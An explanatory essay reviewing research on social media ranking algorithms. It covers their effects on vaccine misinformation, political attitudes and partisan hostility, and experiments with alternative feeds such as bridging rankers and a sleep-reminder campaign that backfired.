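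Surveys have found similar results. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram more was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. However, this test would miss cases where a reader correctly judges a story to be true but still draws the wrong conclusion from it.

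### True stories about vaccines

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much of this harm occurred on Facebook during the first three months of the US vaccine rollout. They reasoned that a post's total effect depends on how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single false claim lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other, 10,122 people saw headlines from a set of 90 widely shared articles. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers took this into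 account, whether the claim was false made no significant difference.

They then used ratings from members of the public and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had viewed the link. A rough version of the calculation for flagged falsehoods uses the 8.7 million views and 233 million American users that CIDRAP's *Study* reports:

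$$\frac{8.7\text{ million views}}{233\text{ million users}}\times 1.5\text{ points}\approx 0.06\text{ points per user}$$

Using a separate prediction for each link, Allen and colleagues estimated that stories flagged by fact-checkers lowered US Facebook users' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by 0.05 percentage points. Their estimate for unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine was 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Each view of an unflagged story had a smaller effect on average, but these stories had hundreds of millions of views.

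The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, a death the CDC was investigating. It had 54.9 million views, or 0.24 per user. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by only about 0.2 points, a seventh of the effect of an average false claim, the article would have matched the estimated damage from all the flagged falsehoods combined.

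A true story about a death after vaccination can mislead because it leaves out how many people would have died anyway. If 10 million people with a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of death are vaccinated, about 380 of them will die within two weeks even if the vaccine is perfectly safe. Any of those deaths could lead to an accurate headline, and most people who scroll past it will not read far enough to learn that the cause is in doubt.

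Allen and colleagues estimated that without the vaccine-sceptical content, as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated. The figure depends on large assumptions. People reported their intentions immediately after reading a headline, but in a feed they might have ignored it or forgotten it by the next day. The calculation also adds up the effects of repeated exposure, although a fifth worrying headline may have less effect than the first. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only links and leaves out videos, photos and plain text posts. The 46-fold gap is more reliable than the 3 million, because an error that affected both kinds of story equally would not change it.

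So few people may have seen the flagged links partly because Facebook reduced their distribution, so the study doesn't show that fact-checking was useless. It also doesn't establish how many of the *Tribune* article's views came from the ranking and how many from friends sharing it.

### The limits of rules about false items

By these estimates, removing every flagged link would have prevented about 2% of the damage (0.05 of the combined 2.33 points). Stricter enforcement would have caught more falsehoods but not the *Tribune* article, which broke no rule against false claims. Banning the article would also be hard to justify, because the public has a legitimate interest in possible side effects, and a rule against true reports that discourage vaccination could suppress the first warning of a real danger.

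Efforts to remove vaccine misinformation during the pandemic had disappointing results. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) reports that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, and some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine material did not visibly fall. In one sample of tweets, vaccine-sceptical communities produced about 25% before Twitter introduced its rules and about 60% by the end of 2022, according to *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Retweets of their posts also rose from about one per 500 followers to one per 200. The rules may not have caused these changes, since other users may have lost interest in discussing vaccines.

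Platforms do not always enforce their own rules. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes how researchers reported more than 300 misleading climate videos in French or Spanish. TikTok limited the reach of only a few, and YouTube did not reply.

Allen suggests that platforms should prioritize reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers. Platforms would then consider how many people the content could reach as well as whether it is false, and they could respond without removing it. Rand puts some of the responsibility on editors, who could ask whether a headline will leave readers with a false impression even if every word is accurate. Editors who do this may lose clicks to less careful rivals.

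### Crowd-written notes

Another response is to add context. On X, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears publicly only if contributors who have often disagreed rate it helpful. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a similar system. Notes suit true but misleading stories better than "false" labels do, because a note can supply the missing comparison, such as how many vaccinated people would have died of other causes. Allen argues that crowdsourced fact-checking works surprisingly well.

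The need for agreement makes notes slow to appear, which limits how much harm they can prevent. Li and Gao's simulation assumes that, ignoring busy and quiet hours, a tweet gets about 64% of its first day's views in the first six hours and 88% in the first twelve. Even a note that neutralised every later view would then prevent at most 36% of the first day's harm if it appeared after six hours, and 12% if it appeared after twelve. A late note can still help when people revive an old story.

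AdNews reports that when Meta ended its fact-checking programme, it also ended the system of strikes that penalised pages for repeatedly posting misinformation. Unlike a note, which corrects a single post, a strike could reduce the reach of a page's later posts. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to problematic content could rise considerably without formal enforcement, so the low figures from 2020 may not describe Facebook today.

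### Whether the alarm is overstated

Budak and colleagues think public debate exaggerates average exposure, blames algorithms for what users seek out, and mistakes correlation for cause. They note that Americans estimate 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. If people believe that so much of it is false, exaggerated warnings could themselves damage trust in accurate news. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, mainly tested ways of showing people more constructive posts, because reducing misleading content may achieve little if most users rarely see it.

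Other scholars disagree. Scientific American describes a commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. The disagreement is partly about which users matter most. A false claim that has no effect on the median user could still lead a few committed believers to harass an election official, and an experiment that compares average attitudes would not detect that effect. Budak and colleagues accept this, and want platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers and to be held accountable for the tools that let extremists find and profit from an audience.

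The evidence that exposure is rare and concentrated mostly concerns unreliable sources, but the *Tribune* article in the vaccine study reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users. The low figures for fake news don't show that misleading content does little harm, because they leave out most of the damage estimated in that study.

Ranking could also affect people who never see a false post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Platforms' A/B tests miss this effect, as would an experiment that alters a few thousand feeds. If the argument is right, ranking could do harm even when experiments find no effect, but the argument needs its own evidence. Studies of German newspapers and European parties suggest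 that publishers respond to ranking changes, but not that they publish more falsehoods as a result.

Nearly all the measurements come from the United States and Western Europe, where platforms put the most effort into moderation. Budak and colleagues report that in 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, with only 13% of that time going to countries other than the United States. In 2021 Facebook was available in 110 languages and had people reviewing content in 70. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to misinformation to be higher where moderation is thinner and reliable news is scarcer.

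## Effects on political attitudes and hostility

Two large experiments in *Nature* seem to conflict on whether feeds change people's politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found no measurable change in the attitudes of thousands of Facebook users whose feeds were altered. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on the algorithm moved users' opinions to the right.

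The two teams changed different things about the feed. "Political effects" can also refer to effects on what people think about issues and events, which party they support, or how they feel about the other side. A feed could affect one of these without affecting the others.

### Measuring hostility between parties

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 45.

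Cunningham (2023), in a critique of the Facebook research, cites data showing that the average gap between how warmly Americans rate their own party and the other party grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020. Nearly all of the growth came from colder feelings towards the other party. The rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of answers in 1978, which was about 23 degrees.

Researchers use "polarization" to describe more than affective polarization, which is dislike of the other side. The 2018 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks reported that "political polarization" fell by 0.16 SD, but one of the seven items in that index asked how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Cunningham points out that without this item the effect halves and is no longer significant, and that the two measures of affective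 polarization did not change significantly. People who left Facebook saw less news that favoured their own side, but there is little evidence that they disliked the other side any less.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and a team of academics ran several feed experiments from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. In one, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the chronological feed cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1% and exposure to uncivil posts by almost half, but raised the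 share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues or political knowledge, although the researchers had predicted that it would reduce polarization. The study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Nyhan and colleagues kept the ranked feed for 23,377 Facebook users but, for half of them, demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. On a typical day, users in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while users in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. None of eight planned measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook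 feeds. According to Cunningham, this lowered users' knowledge of the news by 0.07 SD but did not significantly change polarization.

Such large changes to the feed probably had so little effect partly because most of it was not about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook. At that rate, only three or four of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day would have been political. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than sources on the other side did. Their share of posts rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, while the other side's rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, and they could still watch partisan television.

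Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but did not increase it, because they thought an increase would be unethical. They warn that an increase might raise polarization more than a reduction lowers it. They also could not measure how years of earlier Facebook use had affected people's views.

### Meta's emergency measures

The control group in the chronological-feed experiment did not have Facebook's normal algorithm throughout. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the study, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Meta designed these changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. In a separate dataset of links, Bagchi and colleagues found that these sources' share of news views fell by about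 24% from 3 November.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures would explain roughly a fifth of that difference if they lowered the ranked share by 24% for about the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment. With the chronological share set at 100, the ranked share was 59, and it would have been about 68 without the measures. If the 24% fall had lasted the whole experiment, the ranked share without the measures would have been 78, and they would explain almost half of the difference. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

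Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have been different with another ranking system. That answers the general objection, but they did not tell readers that the system had changed partway through. The criticism is stronger against the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from unreliable sources than against the null results on attitudes. A harsher everyday feed might have affected people more, but Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes. In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups used the ranked feed, so the comparison was still fair, though it may not apply to an ordinary month.

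Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous and transparent but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, recorded which feed they were using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, because random assignment switched the algorithm on for some of the chronological users and off for some of the algorithmic users.

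About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a range from 0.04 to 0.21. That would take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The individual questions give a better idea of the change:

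- 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
- 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4%.
- The share of people's policy priorities that matched Republican ones, such as immigration and crime, was 42.5%, compared with 37.8%.

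Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these attitudes. The estimated effect on the combined index was 0.017 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, so a small sample does not explain the null result. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization.

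### Why switching off can miss an effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that participants would have seen in each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3%. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. People who switched to the algorithm then followed more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed.

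Suppose the algorithm introduces Anna and Ben to the same ten activists, and both start following them. Two years later, researchers put Anna on a chronological feed and leave Ben on the algorithmic one. Anna still sees the activists' posts because she follows them. If the activists have changed both users' opinions, comparing them will not reveal it. The researchers would need to compare them with someone who had never used the algorithm.

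Direct evidence supports part of this explanation. At the end of the study, Gauthier and colleagues examined participants' chronological feeds, whichever feed they had been using. Those who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched, so their feeds would still have differed if they had then turned the algorithm off.

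However, new follows probably do not explain the whole effect. Switching on the algorithm raised the share of users who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points. If those additional followers accounted for the entire shift of 0.12 SD, they would have had to move by more than three SD on average, which is implausible. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and the recommended posts may have persuaded some users directly. Opinions that the algorithm changed in 2021 would also not necessarily change back after seven weeks without it.

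Another possibility is that people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The researchers found the same results after adjusting for these differences, but could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured in a minority who had rejected X's default, and may not apply to other users.

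The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The study took place after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi notes that an algorithm that maximises engagement could favour other political views in another country.

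### Moving hostile posts up or down

A researcher can also leave most of the feed alone and move only the posts most likely to cause hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025), using a browser extension that rearranged the feed as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

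The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one trial, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added extra hostile posts to the treated group's feeds.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
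| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. This comparison makes a week's effect sound more lasting than the evidence shows, because nobody measured how participants felt a month later, and the effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the final survey. The margins of error on warmth also come close to zero, with a range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first trial. But the two trials moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

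In the first trial, the extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each treated user's feed. In the second, it added only 11, yet the effects on warmth were about the same size. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' warning that adding divisive content may have a larger effect than removing it, but the evidence is only suggestive, because users might not have read many of the demoted posts anyway.

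Neither trial significantly changed the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. A company might therefore be able to demote such posts without losing much engagement, although a drop of a few percent could go undetected in trials of this size.

### Partisan skew on TikTok

Researchers can check whether a feed treats the two parties alike before asking whether it changes opinions. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to do this in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. According to the team's own description of the work, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, they set up 21 phones every week for 27 weeks and made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching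 whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced usable data, covering more than 280,000 recommended videos.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. These attacks made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw.

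The researchers built 48 statistical models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower numbers explained the imbalance, and none fully did. But TikTok also uses signals outsiders cannot see, such as watch time. If attacks on Democrats held viewers' attention for longer, the models would not account for it. The training videos were not perfectly matched, since the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that TikTok favoured Republicans on purpose.

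The researchers also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report seeing content that favoured their own side, which is consistent with the audit's findings. The survey did not test whether the videos changed anyone's opinions.

### Which disagreements are real

| Study | Platform and length | Change to the feed | Opinions on issues and news | Feelings towards the other side |
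|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Ranked to chronological | No significant change | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 3 months | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change |
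| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 10 days | Hostile posts moved down or added | Not a main outcome | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok, 27 weeks | None (audit) | Not measured | Not measured |

The results from Meta and X agree where they can be compared. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on users' attitudes on either company's platforms. None of the Meta experiments switched it on for people who didn't already have it, so nobody knows whether doing so on Facebook would have produced the effect found on X.

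The results on hostility are harder to reconcile. The smallest effect that Guess and colleagues could detect, about 0.03 SD, equals 0.7 degrees at the 1978 spread of answers. Even if answers are now twice as spread out, it would equal 1.4 degrees, still less than the effect Piccardi and colleagues found. Imprecision therefore does not explain the difference, but the size of the change to the feed might. Uncivil posts made up only about 3% of Facebook feeds, so halving them altered one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of a category that made up a tenth of the feed, or about nine posts in every hundred, and they recruited only people who regularly saw political posts.

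That explanation fits X less well. The 2023 audit of Twitter found more hostility in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one. Yet switching between X's feeds a few months later did not change how people felt about the other party. The difference in hostility may have been too small to affect those feelings, or people may react to a sudden change and then get used to it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which changed feeds for six months, reduced affective polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations.

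Researchers also disagree about why some feeds lean to the right. In the Twitter data from February 2023, the algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones. Efstratiou and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared once they accounted for agitating posts, attention from Musk and verification. On that evidence, the algorithm rewarded a style that was more common on the right. On TikTok, however, visible measures of engagement did not explain the skew, and audits have reached different conclusions about its direction.

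The widest disagreement is over how much social media has contributed to rising polarization in the United States. Cunningham argues that the Meta experiments cannot settle this because they changed only part of one platform for individual users, and the surveys came only about six weeks later on average. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. A measured effect of 0.03 SD would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a substantial part of the total rise in polarization of about 1.1 SD.

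Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause of affective polarization, which had been growing for some twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and it has not risen consistently in other countries. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan material.

An experiment on new users would avoid some of these problems, because no algorithm would yet have influenced whom they follow. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can run their own recommendation systems on open platforms such as Bluesky without the company's permission. They could assign newcomers to different feeds from the first day, and no company could change the ranking halfway through. But people who join Bluesky may differ from Facebook or X users,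 so the results might not apply to those larger platforms.

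## Whether a better ranking formula can remove the harms

Researchers who can run their own feeds can also test feeds designed to do less harm. Several teams have done so, with modest results. The argument that no ranking formula could remove the harms rests on five premises:

1. People want different things from a feed, so a better formula has no agreed target.
2. Many of the harms are slow and collective, and ordinary A/B tests miss them.
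3. Users, content makers and the system adapt to a change, sometimes in ways that undo it.
4. Companies lose money by adopting some of the fixes.
5. Part of the harm comes from social networks and human choices rather than from ranking.

Only the premise about networks and choices implies that an ideal formula, adopted everywhere, would still leave some harm. If the premises about targets, tests and adaptation are true, a good formula is hard to find. If the premise about money is true, a company might find a good formula but not use it, which is a reason to change the company's incentives. Even if all five premises are true, a better formula could still reduce the harms.

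### Disagreement about what a feed is for

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of specialists, cites a study that listed more than thirty values a recommender could serve, including self-expression, informativeness and safety. The report acknowledges that people disagree about which values a platform should promote, and whether it should promote any. The values also conflict. A rule that demotes angry posts might give many users a calmer evening, but it would also demote a tenant's angry post about a winter without heating.

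Survey-trained ranking relies on users to judge what they see. The platform asks a small share of users about a small share of posts, then trains a model to predict how other users would answer about other posts. Facebook has asked whether a post was "good for the world", and YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day. The platform can then add the predicted answer to its scoring formula.

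In the earlier invented example, a calm post scored 0.15 and an angry one 0.34. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the calm post worth their time, and a 30% chance for the angry one. If that answer has a weight of 1, the same as a like, the calm post ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.64. If the weight is below about 0.63, the angry post still ranks higher. The company can learn from surveys what users think of the posts, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give their answers.

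Moehring and colleagues cite research in which combining survey answers with engagement data raised users' reported satisfaction. But satisfied users may still be hostile to one another. When researchers re-ranked Twitter feeds by stated preference, attacks on the other political side were about as common as before.

Bridging-based ranking aims to favour content that people on opposing sides are likely to value. One method predicts how each side would rate a post from 1 to 5 and uses the lower rating. A post that Democrats would rate 5 and Republicans 1 scores 1, while a post that both would rate 3 scores 3, although the two posts have the same average. Another method uses software to look for signs of compassion, curiosity or reasoning in a post, regardless of who approves of it.

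Designers of bridging algorithms must also decide what good political conversation looks like. The team behind one ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a large experiment on alternative feeds, added posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues report that the team excluded strongly partisan posts from either side, and posts that a language model rated as too pessimistic. A campaigner who thinks the facts justify pessimism could reasonably object to excluding the pessimistic posts.

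User controls let people set different targets for themselves. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms offer a choice of recommenders, including at least one designed for users' long-term benefit, and let people say which kinds of content they want to see or block. They cite experiments in which people noticed changes to their feeds and made good use of tools that gave them more control. In the TikTok audit described earlier, pressing "Not interested" cut a topic to about the level a new account would see.

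But controls do little for people who never use them. About three-quarters of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were using the default feed when they joined the study. Controls also can't protect people who don't use the platform, as in the earlier vaccination example.

The lack of an agreed target is a problem for every formula, including the ones platforms use now. It is a good reason to offer users choices and explain the defaults, but it doesn't justify keeping the present weights. Some improvements also need little agreement about values, since people who disagree about politics may all want a feed that is easier to close late at night.

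### Long-term test groups

A long-term test group, or holdout, is a set of users who don't get the company's new changes for a year or more. It measures the combined effect of everything the company launched in that time, while an ordinary A/B test measures one change for a short time.

Suppose a company makes fifty changes in a year, and each lowers users' satisfaction by 0.002 standard deviations (SD). The company would need about 3.9 million people in each group to detect one such change reliably. If the effects add up, the total after a year is 0.1 SD, which the company could detect by comparing groups of about 1,600 people. It would then know that satisfaction had fallen, but not which changes were responsible.

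Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts continuously, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms typically don't disclose their experiments, so little is publicly known about what existing holdouts have achieved.

A holdout works best for harms that build up within one person, such as lost sleep or a growing habit. It is much worse at detecting collective harms, such as angrier headlines, because the exempt users read the same newspapers as everyone else. To measure those harms, the company would have to exempt a whole region. It would also have to measure each harm directly, since tracking only return visits won't show that people are sleeping badly.

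Some damage may also be permanent by the time a test detects it. Moehring and colleagues describe systemic harms as large-scale effects, often caused by feedback between a recommender and other institutions, that later design improvements cannot simply undo. For example, if a local newspaper closes after losing its readers to a feed, changing a weight in the feed's ranking formula won't bring the newspaper back.

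Short A/B tests miss some of the harm. Companies could catch more of it by running longer and larger tests, though they would catch some of it too late.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines the effects of these videos.

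The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, it added a bonus to the score of the reminder videos whenever someone in this group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m.:

$$\text{score}=f(\text{user},\text{video},\text{context})+b$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary score and $b$ is the bonus. The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it, and the bonus stopped once the user had received one reminder. The platform's average user receives about 400 videos a day, so the change to the feed was tiny.

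Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each of the treatment and control groups and followed them for eight weeks after the campaign.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Time playing short videos | +2.71% | Smaller gains for several weeks |
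| Time watching live streams | No clear change | No clear change |

These averages cover everyone assigned to the treatment, but only 18.5% of them received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%. That is a large response to a video of under thirty seconds, and Luo and colleagues think it was mostly caused by what the system showed people afterwards.

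Their explanation resembles the earlier example of the user who was shown only cooking videos. The system had shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little evidence of whether they liked it. The bonus put a celebrity in their feeds, and some of them watched. A viewing record shows that someone watched a video to the end, even if the video told them to put down the phone. The system therefore used these views as evidence of the users' tastes and recommended more entertainment of a similar kind.

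The feeds' content changed in a way that fits this explanation. During the campaign, games rose from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. The shares of anime, sports and celebrity entertainment also rose, while those of books, cars and current affairs fell. Most of these shifts continued after the bonus ended. The topics that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds.

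The videos seem not to have acted as advertisements for celebrities, because people became more likely to watch recommended videos on almost every topic, with no clear link to celebrities. Advertising should have increased viewing of celebrity-related recommendations in particular. The videos might also have made people fonder of the whole platform, but then live-stream viewing should have risen too. Luo and colleagues cannot completely rule this explanation out.

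They also used changes in the feeds to infer the system's learning, without observing the model itself. In one test, they predicted that the share of celebrity content would rise most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern but give only weak support, because the differences between groups are within the margin of error. Habit may also explain part of the lasting effect, since the 2020 experiment on phone use found that using an app more now leads to using it more later.

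The campaign clearly failed to reduce late-night use, whatever the mechanism. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the extra use did. They warn that short A/B tests can miss effects of this kind. In this case, the first week was enough to show that the campaign backfired, but a short test would have missed how long the effect lasted.

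The result is strong evidence against adding a well-meant video to a feed that still maximises engagement, but weaker evidence against changing what the system maximises. If the formula had penalised videos that kept people watching after 1 a.m., the system could have used the same responses to hold those videos back at night.

Time limits like those in the 2020 phone experiment also avoid the problem, because they don't depend on the recommender. They cut use by 22 minutes a day but didn't change what people saw in their remaining time.

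Content makers adapt as well, and any new formula gives them something to exploit. Two of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were meant to use a measure of "nuance", but Stray and colleagues dropped it after finding that it mostly detected long comments. If a large platform had ranked posts by that measure, people would soon have learned to pad their posts. But adaptation can also help, as when German newspapers posted a wider mix of political views after Facebook changed its ranking. Adaptation is a reason to keep checking a new formula after launch and to expect some of its effects to be surprising.

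### What better feeds cost companies

Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that advertising revenue and weak competition give social media companies little reason to adopt better feeds. New competitors don't necessarily help, as TikTok's success led YouTube and Instagram to build similar feeds, which still maximise engagement. Cooper and Arnao note that platforms have used bridging to choose which notes appear on misleading posts, but not to rank their main feeds.

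Some fixes cost platforms money. When researchers hid toxic posts, people on Facebook saw about a quarter fewer advertisements. But Moehring and colleagues cite other research in which ranking for values besides engagement reduced engagement only slightly or moderately. The largest independent test of such ranking is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

Stray and colleagues tested five new ranking algorithms, three chosen from a competition they held and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual feeds, and their analysis covers 9,386 Americans.

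| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with signs of compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | No significant change |
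| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues equate this with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is less desirable than feeling warmer towards the other.

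All five estimates point in the same direction, but the experiment was too small to show which ranker worked best. Diverse Approval comes closest to the usual definition of bridging, but its effect was not significant on its own. It also relied on a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the researchers did not systematically check those predictions. Its users may therefore have seen posts that did not actually appeal to both parties.

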